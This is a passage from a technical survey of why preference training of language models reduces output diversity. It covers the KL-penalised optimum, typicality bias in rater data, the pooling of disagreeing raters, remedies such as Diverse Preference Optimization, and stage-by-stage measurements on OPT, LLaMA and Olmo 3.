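where H(p) is the entropy of the model's answers. The penalty thus includes a bonus for spreading probability widely, along with a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that score individual steps of reasoning, uses this identity to prove that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. The model therefore cannot become deterministic, which the paper describes as avoiding mode collapse. But the guaranteed probability can be tiny. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, the less popular answer survives with a probability of one in a million.

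The KL penalty also limits how far the entropy can fall. The optimal model must score at least as well on the training objective as the reference model, which has zero penalty, so β times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in average reward. Suppose the reference model writes résumés for ten equally likely jobs and training raises the average reward by one point. At β = 1, the divergence is at most 1, and the effective number of jobs (of order 1) cannot fall below 10/e, or about 3.7. At β = 0.05, the divergence can be as high as 20. Always choosing the same job produces a divergence of only ln 10, or about 2.3, so the limit no longer rules it out. It would allow collapse onto one answer even if the reference model had e²⁰, or about 485 million, equally likely answers.

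At β = 0.05, the penalty for always writing the marketing résumé is only about 0.12 points of reward. If that résumé's reward is more than 0.12 above the average, the model scores better by always writing it than by keeping all ten jobs equally likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.12 means that raters prefer the higher-reward résumé only about 53% of the time.

The penalty protects variety well if β is large compared with the differences in reward. Training may also stop long before the model reaches the optimum, and Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, though it does not change the optimum. Kirk and colleagues varied β to test how much a larger value helps in real training.

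### Collapse during training

The optimum describes where training should end, but a model can also lose variety on the way there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising average reward is enough to cause this. In their simplified setting, the model has one adjustable score for each possible answer, and its probabilities are the exponentials of these scores, rescaled to sum to one. Under gradient ascent on the average reward, without a KL penalty, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate

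pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average. Because an answer's own probability multiplies its update, the more common of two equally good answers gains faster, which makes it more common still.

For example, suppose two good answers each have a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent, while a bad answer has a reward of 0 and starts at 70 per cent. By the time training has reduced the bad answer to below 2 per cent, the good ones are at about 90 and 8 per cent. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11, although their rewards are equal.

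Collapse is not inevitable, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. If every answer has the same reward, all the values of a are zero and nothing changes. A KL penalty also pulls equally good answers back towards their reference ratio, although only weakly when β is small. Still, this account of collapse helps explain a result that the optimum alone does not. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In theory the two numbers should have kept their reference ratio, but all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured.

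As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by the fraction of current samples that give the same answer. If eight of ten résumés are for marketing jobs and two are for software jobs, and each has a reward of 1, the reward becomes 1.25 for each marketing résumé and 5 for each software résumé. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16 to 44 per cent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 per cent for three-dimensional structures and from 10 to 61 per cent for Boolean programs.

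The method depends on recognising when two answers are the same, which is much harder for essays than for puzzles. It also needs enough samples to estimate how often each answer appears. With groups of four samples, the model found only 18 per cent of the causal graphs. In theory, the method makes the model give answers in proportion to their reward, so an answer with half the reward appears half as often, and many mediocre answers could together appear more often than the best ones.

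### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the loss of variety, changing it should restore some variety. Researchers have tried several changes, which reduce quality to different degrees.

**Preference matching.** Xiao and colleagues looked for a bonus R(p) that would make the optimal model match the raters. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and requiring p to be proportional to exp(r) gives

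R(p) + p R′(p) = −log p + constant.

The solution is R(p) = −log p, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log p is the entropy, so the right objective is reward plus entropy, with an entropy weight of exactly 1 and no reference model.

In practice, using the entropy bonus without a reference model produced unnatural text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and without a reference model only the reward model keeps their probability down. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for answers to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest.

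For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the change was supposed to encourage diversity. These entropy values look like per-token averages, so the longer answers may still have been more varied as a whole, but the experiment does not establish that.

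**Separate weights.** Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts, with a weight α on entropy and a weight β on similarity to the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to

p₀(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α ).

Ordinary RLHF is the case α = β. Raising α above β acts like a higher temperature on whole answers, which preserves their ranking. Ordinary temperature applies to one token at a time and can change the ranking. Suppose a model starts a job title with "Marketing" 65 per cent of the time and otherwise writes just "Nurse". After "Marketing", it writes "manager" 65 per cent of the time and "assistant" 35 per cent of the time. "Marketing manager" is then the most likely title, at 42 per cent, and "Nurse" has 35 per cent. With a token temperature of 2, "Nurse" rises to 42 per cent and "Marketing manager" falls to 33 per cent.

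Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and α up to 11 times β. They compared it with an ordinary DPO model at various temperatures, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. On all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures, their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature. When the DPO model could also use sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens, their method was best on six of the nine. Quality still declined at high values of α, but most answers made sense.

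The drawback is clearest in mathematics. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best, and models with a larger α were less accurate when given one attempt. On hard school-level problems, the new method beat DPO by 10 per cent when both had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

An entropy bonus should increase variety whatever reduced it, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the cause. A multiple-choice test gives more direct evidence because it includes the SFT model from which preference training started. DPO made the model's probabilities less accurate predictions of how often it was right, as expected if DPO puts too much probability on the model's top answer. Raising α reversed this, and high enough values gave better calibration than the SFT model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

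**Rescaled rewards.** GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged and raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. They set a threshold for a good answer and pick z, the answer above it to which the reference model gives the highest probability. Every other answer y above the threshold then gets the reward r(z) + β log(p₀(z)/p₀(y)). In the formula for the optimum, the extra term cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. If the marketing résumé is twice as likely as an equally good software résumé and β is 0.05, the software résumé needs only 0.035 extra points.

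With this change, many of the runs on the task of outputting 1 or 2 produced both numbers about equally often, which supports the diagnosis for equal rewards. The evidence from open-ended chat is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a learned reward model, then counted functionally distinct answers on a separate set of prompts. The starting model averaged 4.01, a standard algorithm 3.88, and the new method 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the standard algorithm had caused little measurable loss of variety for the change to repair. Embedding distance fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with or without the change. The new method lost little quality. Its training reward was 15.3 to 15.4, compared with 15.6 for the standard algorithm, and a second reward model scored its answers higher.

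**Quality multiplied by diversity.** In all the objectives so far except the frequency correction, an answer's reward does not depend on what else the model has written, so the tenth marketing résumé gets the same reward as the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sample a group of answers to each prompt and use a classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. They multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two keeps two thirds of its score, and the other two keep their full scores. They multiply the quality and diversity scores rather than add them because the two are on different scales, and training on the sum could improve one at the expense of the other.

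Li and colleagues applied this to two Llama models that had already been through post-training. The table compares win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length, and the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark:

| Training | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
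| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training the smaller model on quality alone cut its number of distinct answers by more than half, though its score for distinct 4-grams fell only from 93.9 to 92.8. Giving extra reward to unlikely answers recovered some of the variety but lowered the win rate. Rewarding the product of quality and diversity raised both, and Li and colleagues suggest that more varied samples helped the model find better answers during training.

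The gain in diversity may be somewhat overstated, because the study's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's. The win rates may also fail to reflect some drawbacks. For example, one prompt asked for a single shop where the user could buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named three different shops in four answers but added a long justification each time.

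The developer can also choose the mix of answers directly. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) do this for viewpoints with stance-distribution matching, which maximises reward while keeping the share of each viewpoint close to a chosen target.

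## How preference data favour the usual answer

The training objective magnifies small gaps in reward, so the small gaps in real preference data matter a great deal. Some arise because raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, and others because developers merge the judgments of people who disagree into a single score.

### A bonus for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more when they have met them before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method for recovering variety, argue that raters bring these tendencies to preference data. They write the measured reward as

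r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The log-probability stands for familiarity, because a base model learns to give high probability to the kind of text that people often write.

The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward adds a factor of exp((α/β) log p₀), which is p₀ raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving

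p\*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(x, y)/β ).

Suppose a reference model tells one of two equally good jokes 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Without the bias, the optimal model would keep these shares at any β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so the ratio between the shares rises from 2.33 to 2.33⁶, or about 161, and the first joke's share rises to about 99 per cent. The raters' bias here is mild, since only 60 per cent of them would pick the more usual joke. Even with α = 0.1, the first joke's share would rise to 84 per cent.

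Among equally good answers, the exponent works like a low temperature applied to whole answers, so the model mostly gives the answer that was already most likely. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one every time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road.

### Estimating the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of answers of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which contractors rated each answer from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and separately for correctness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. They then used a Bradley-Terry regression to predict from the difference in log-probability which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

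| Base model | Pairs | Control for correctness | Estimate of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 | equal ratings | 0.57 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 | equal ratings | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283 | difference included in the regression | 0.46 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283 | difference included in the regression | 0.49 |

In the matched pairs, an advantage of one standard deviation in log-probability multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47, so an answer with that advantage would be rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time. The standard errors were 0.05 to 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

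These estimates can't be put directly into the formula for the optimum, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, roughly the typical length in HelpSteer, the total log-probability is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7.

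The bias could still have a large effect. Suppose a reference model writes two kinds of résumé equally often, and one kind is a standard deviation more predictable word by word. If the odds that raters prefer the more predictable kind are 1.42 to 1, the odds that the optimal model at β = 0.1 writes that kind are 1.42¹⁰ to 1, or about 33 to 1, which is 97 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so this test did not control for quality. GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, and another mixes several sources. The pattern may therefore also affect models trained on AI judgments.

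### Familiarity or quality?

Two answers with the same correctness rating may still differ in quality. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), contractors also rated coherence, complexity and verbosity. Coherence had the second-highest correlation with helpfulness, at 0.63 compared with 0.85 for correctness, but Zhang and colleagues did not match answers on coherence.

A base model's probabilities partly measure coherence, so some of the estimated α may reflect raters' preference for clear and consistent writing. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues judge the coherence of their model's answers by perplexity under a base model, treating lower perplexity as better. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability per token, so it contains the same information as the measure of familiarity.

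The choice of pairs makes this more likely. Pairs with equal helpfulness ratings add no information to a regression that predicts which answer was rated more helpful. Correctness and helpfulness usually go together, so pairs with equal correctness but different helpfulness are unusual. In these pairs, something other than correctness made one answer more helpful. It could be familiarity, but also coherence or a useful extra detail.

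HelpSteer also contains many summarising, rewriting and extraction tasks, in which the prompt includes a source text. An answer that stays close to the source is more probable given the prompt, and it is often better. All the answers came from one 43-billion-parameter model. An estimate from such data may not apply to jokes and stories, where the loss of variety is most noticeable.

In the four other datasets, larger base models generally showed a stronger association between probability and preference. This fits either explanation, because a larger model is probably a better guide to both what people find familiar and what is well written. Adding coherence and length to the HelpSteer regression would be a simple way to narrow the possibilities.

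The measured reward is the same under either explanation, so the optimal model is equally concentrated, but the right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If raters just like familiar text, developers could subtract α log p₀ from the reward. If α partly reflects coherence, the same correction would penalise coherent writing. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, so collecting more comparisons would not help.

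### Names that are rare in books

The formula predicts that training amplifies what the reference model already favours. Some of the most repetitive features of model-written stories are hard to explain this way if the reference is a base model. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and more than half featured a lighthouse.

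These words are rare in fiction by people. The table gives their frequency per million words in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels, and in the fiction among Olmo 3's training data:

| Word | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

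The frequency of a word in all fiction is not the same as its probability after a bare request for a story, so a base model might still favour Elias in that setting. The reference model is also normally the SFT model, which may have learned the name from example answers. If raters favour what is typical under the base model while the penalty keeps training close to the SFT model, the optimum becomes

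p\*(y) ∝ p_SFT(y) × p_base(y)^(α/β) × exp( r_true(y)/β ).

A habit from SFT could then survive preference training, but typicality bias would strengthen it only if the base model also found it likely.

Preference data may contribute to the habit more directly. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of the 11 words in 3.0 per cent of the stories in Olmo 3's SFT data, 8.0 per cent of those in its DPO data and 10.9 per cent of those in its reinforcement learning data. They counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, but DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, so if Elias is just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs would not generally train the model to favour the name. The prompts may also differ between stages. Most of the SFT stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the post-training stories overall include a lot of fan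 fiction, in which the characters already have names.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards the safest material and away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories. They leave this idea to future work.

### Raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

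The proof assumes unlimited data that cover all pairs evenly, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For each answer a this gives

Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ P(a over b), summed over all other answers b.

The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of other answers. The left-hand side grows with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

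Pooling can therefore favour an answer that is nobody's favourite. Suppose there are ten unusual jokes and one standard pun. Each joke is the favourite of a tenth of the raters, and everyone ranks the pun second. In a comparison between the pun and any of the jokes, 90 per cent of raters choose the pun, so the reward model scores it ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above each joke. If the reference model produces all eleven equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 produces the pun practically every time. The pun wins because raters disagree about which joke is best, but each prefers the pun to the other nine. Typicality bias would also favour the pun, but this example does not assume it.

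Pooling also loses information about how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80 per cent of users with high incomes, who find it a nuisance, and 20 to the rest. The average value of mentioning it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the assistant should mention it. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal model mentions the grant in about one in a million answers.

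Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. They note that giving extra weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

One proposed alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. Researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers combined the two. The lower combined figure revealed the disagreement, although the model had no information about which instructions each rater had followed.

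Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer by the low end of its range, which made the reward model less likely to rank harmful answers to adversarial prompts above harmless ones. The same rule, applied to jokes or opinions, would penalise any answer that some raters dislike and would probably reduce variety further.

### Choosing different pairs

If preference data favour common answers, developers can choose pairs that favour rare ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this without changing the DPO loss. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

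1. Sample a pool of answers from the model and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the reward range in a "good" group and those near the bottom in a "bad" group. A threshold ρ sets the width of each group as a percentage of the range.
3. Take the rarest answer in the good group as the preferred answer and the most common one in the bad group as the rejected answer.

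If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30 per cent, answers that score 7 or more are good and those that score 3 or less are bad. Ordinary DPO might prefer a marketing résumé with a score of 10, while this method could prefer a rarer nursing résumé with a score of 8. At ρ = 0, the method is the same as DPO on the best and worst answers. An answer can count as rare because it has low probability under the model, because it uses unusual words, or because another language model judges it to be rare.

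Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already post-trained. In one task, the model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. The table gives the average over the three attributes. "Online" means the model produced new answers for the pairs throughout training, and the results for the new method use word frequency to measure rarity.

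| Training | Different values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Lanchantin and colleagues report the online gain over DPO as 45.6 per cent, but this is a difference in percentage points. The share of different values was more than six times as high as with DPO.

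The DPO results also show that variety can fall without any typicality bias in the preferences. The reward was 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, so all valid names earned the same reward. Online DPO raised the number of valid outputs from 4,551 to nearly 10,000 but reduced the average number of different values among them from about 1,100 to about 850. A likely reason is that common answers have a head start during training, as in Sinha and colleagues' account of collapse.

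In a second task, models listed five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30 per cent, the new method's lists contained 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". The new method's lists contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward.

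The gain was much smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave each model's word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each list. Stories based on the new method's lists at ρ = 30 per cent had 814 different words on average, 15 per cent more than the 708 for DPO and 6 per cent more than the 766 for the starting model.

These counts cover only wording. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arc of stories (how their mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Both became more uniform, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. The researchers tentatively conclude that training exploits and amplifies implicit signals in the preferences.

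Diverse Preference Optimization could be vulnerable to this problem because a reward model still decides which answers are good. If the reward model favours stories that end happily, nearly every story in the good group will have a happy ending. Picking the story with the rarest words may change the hero's name and job, but each pair would still teach the model to prefer the happy ending. A measure of rarity based on plot could not fix this if the good group contained no sad stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticises work on recycled words and embedding distances for not specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving.

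## Which training stage narrows outputs

The training objective and the preference data both give reasons to expect preference training to reduce variety. Researchers have to compare models before and after each stage to find out whether it does, and how much variety SFT has already removed. The first public debate about mode collapse in language models lacked such a comparison because OpenAI had not explained how it trained the models being discussed.

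### The early dispute

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) describes text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no single answer. It often assigned the next token a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. When Janus rewrote parts of a reply and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same ending.

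In the post's original title, Janus attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but corrected this later that month because OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to a comment on the follow-up post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This training was supervised, but raters' preferences still determined which outputs the model imitated, much as a reward model does in rejection sampling. Mode collapse therefore does not require RLHF, although human judgments may have contributed to it here.

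A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, and found that the preference for 97 had disappeared. On four prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the two tuned models'. But two of those prompts imitated a computer running a random-number command, and Janus had already reported that a prompt of this kind makes even text-davinci-002 spread its choices.

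The reply also questioned another of Janus's examples, a story about a chatbot's lawyer in which the narrator walked out early in one continuation after another. Davinci produced much the same story, with the narrator leaving in six of ten continuations. However, these were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and a low temperature makes any model's continuations more alike.

Commenters on the reply objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. One cited an anecdote from Janus's post about a model that OpenAI had accidentally overtrained to produce positive text, so that every story ended up at a wedding party. Such a model's entropy could still look normal at each token. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much harder than text-davinci-002 to steer away from sentimental verse. Embedding distance might have resolved the disagreement, but the reply's author had tried it and given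 up because OpenAI's embedding model put similar completions far apart.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released just after the reply was written, showed that the model was less well calibrated after post-training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it rates as 70 per cent likely to be right are right. The reply's author added a note accepting the drop in calibration as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. But the report compared the base model with the finished one, so its result cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Slocum and colleagues did separate the stages in a multiple-choice test, and found that DPO made calibration worse than it had been after SFT. Neither result is much evidence about stories or résumés, because a model can be overconfident about exam questions and still write varied prose.

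### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk and colleagues ran the first detailed comparison of the stages. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF to the resulting SFT model, using PPO at β = 0.05 and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model but leaves the SFT model unchanged. The likely cause of any variety lost in RLHF would be the reward model's preferences if best-of-16 lost as much, and the reinforcement learning if it did not.

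Per-input diversity was much lower after RLHF than after SFT, both in wording (EAD) and in embedding distance. Across-input diversity also fell, but by much less. The measure based on contradiction and entailment (NLI) showed no meaningful difference in either type of diversity.

Best-of-16 outputs varied across inputs at least as much as the SFT model's, in both wording and embedding distance, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone does not explain the across-input loss. They measured per-input diversity, where the loss was larger, only for RLHF and SFT. Sixteen best-of-16 answers to one post would take 256 samples. Their experiment therefore does not show how much of the per-input loss comes from the reward model.

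The team repeated the work with OPT, an older family of base models, at five sizes. The table gives the results for three of them, with best-of-64 in place of best-of-16:

| | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, per input: SFT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Wording, per input: RLHF | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Embedding distance, per input: SFT | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
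| Embedding distance, per input: RLHF | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Embedding distance, across inputs: SFT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Embedding distance, across inputs: RLHF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Embedding distance, across inputs: best-of-64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for wording. The largest RLHF model scored 0.07, so its 16 summaries of a post must have been almost word-for-word copies. The theory predicts this kind of collapse for a small β.

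The OPT results support the finding that RLHF reduces variety among answers to the same prompt, but they weaken two of the other findings. The NLI measure fell sharply for answers to the same prompt at every model size, although it had not done so for LLaMA. The loss of variety across different prompts disappeared in the largest model, where best-of-64 was slightly less varied than RLHF. The evidence that RLHF makes answers more alike is therefore much weaker for different prompts than for the same prompt.

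The loss of variety came with better summaries. GPT-4 judged the LLaMA models' summaries against reference summaries, and those from RLHF beat the references more often than those from SFT. Best-of-16 summaries beat them more often still, so in this experiment the highest quality did not require losing variety across inputs.

Kirk and colleagues then varied β, the weight of the KL penalty. Per-input diversity fell as β rose, although a larger penalty should preserve more variety, and quality generally fell too. The optimal policy cannot explain the lower diversity at every β, because it approaches the SFT model as the penalty grows, and the SFT model's outputs were more varied. Something in the PPO training is a more likely cause.

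*SuperHF* (2023) reports the opposite effect for a method that replaces PPO with repeated supervised training on answers that a reward model scores highly. With a strong KL penalty, the model kept almost all its variety and lost only a little reward. The paper measured variety with METEOR similarity, which mainly compares wording, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that developers cannot rely on β to preserve variety with every algorithm.

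Kirk and colleagues attributed the lack of a clear difference on instruction following to their measures, but another explanation is that the SFT model's outputs were already narrow. They used models from AlpacaFarm, a project whose SFT examples came from text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained that model with PPO, so the SFT model, supposedly untouched by RLHF, had learned to imitate the output of an RLHF model.

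### Comparing preference methods

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this design to newer methods. They trained separate models from one LLaMA-7B SFT model, using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from labels that mark single answers as good or bad, so it does not need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and uses no reference model. They sampled 16 answers for each prompt.

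The average of three diversity measures was similar for all the methods, but embedding distance was lower than for the SFT model after every kind of training except ORPO. This drop is therefore not specific to PPO or to methods with a separate reward model. It also appeared on instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues had found no clear effect.

ORPO may have kept more variety because it continues to imitate example answers, or simply because it changed the model less. On one set of harmful requests, the SFT model gave an unsafe answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for ORPO, 18 per cent for PPO and 11 per cent for DPO. If ORPO preserved variety only by changing the model less, it would be a weak remedy for narrowed outputs.

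Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize to other preference training. The SFT data contained only ordinary instructions, while the preference data also included safety examples, so some of the narrowing may come from the new subject matter. The PPO runs also used a KL penalty of β = 0.4, eight times the value in Kirk and colleagues' main experiment. If the rewards were on a similar scale, the stronger penalty could help explain why the differences were small.

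### Following Olmo 3 from the base model

None of these experiments measured the base model, so they don't show how much variety SFT removes. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at each step of a typical pipeline in a controlled setup. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the diversity of next-token predictions differently from the diversity of generated texts. This supports the commenters who had objected to measuring mode collapse by next-token entropy. According to later work by Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the collapse in creative tasks to the reward-based step.

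Karouzos and colleagues themselves followed Olmo 3 through every stage of its training. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model:

- The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, without a KL penalty.
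- The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- Six RL-Zero models skip both SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values. For most tasks, each model gave 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, in percentage points:

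| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
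| Real user requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| **Average of all 15 tasks** | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |

The two lines kept similar amounts of variety, 38 per cent of the base model's for Think and 34 per cent for Instruct, but lost the rest at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss came at SFT, while Instruct lost a further 23 points at DPO. DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained after SFT from Think (4 points of 38, about a tenth) than from Instruct (23 of 62, more than a third). Karouzos and colleagues' suggested explanation for DPO's smaller effect on Think, that it had less variety left to lose, is therefore incomplete.

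The preference pairs also differed, because the Think line had none of the GPT-judged or multi-turn pairs. The study did not swap the two datasets, so it cannot separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting checkpoint.

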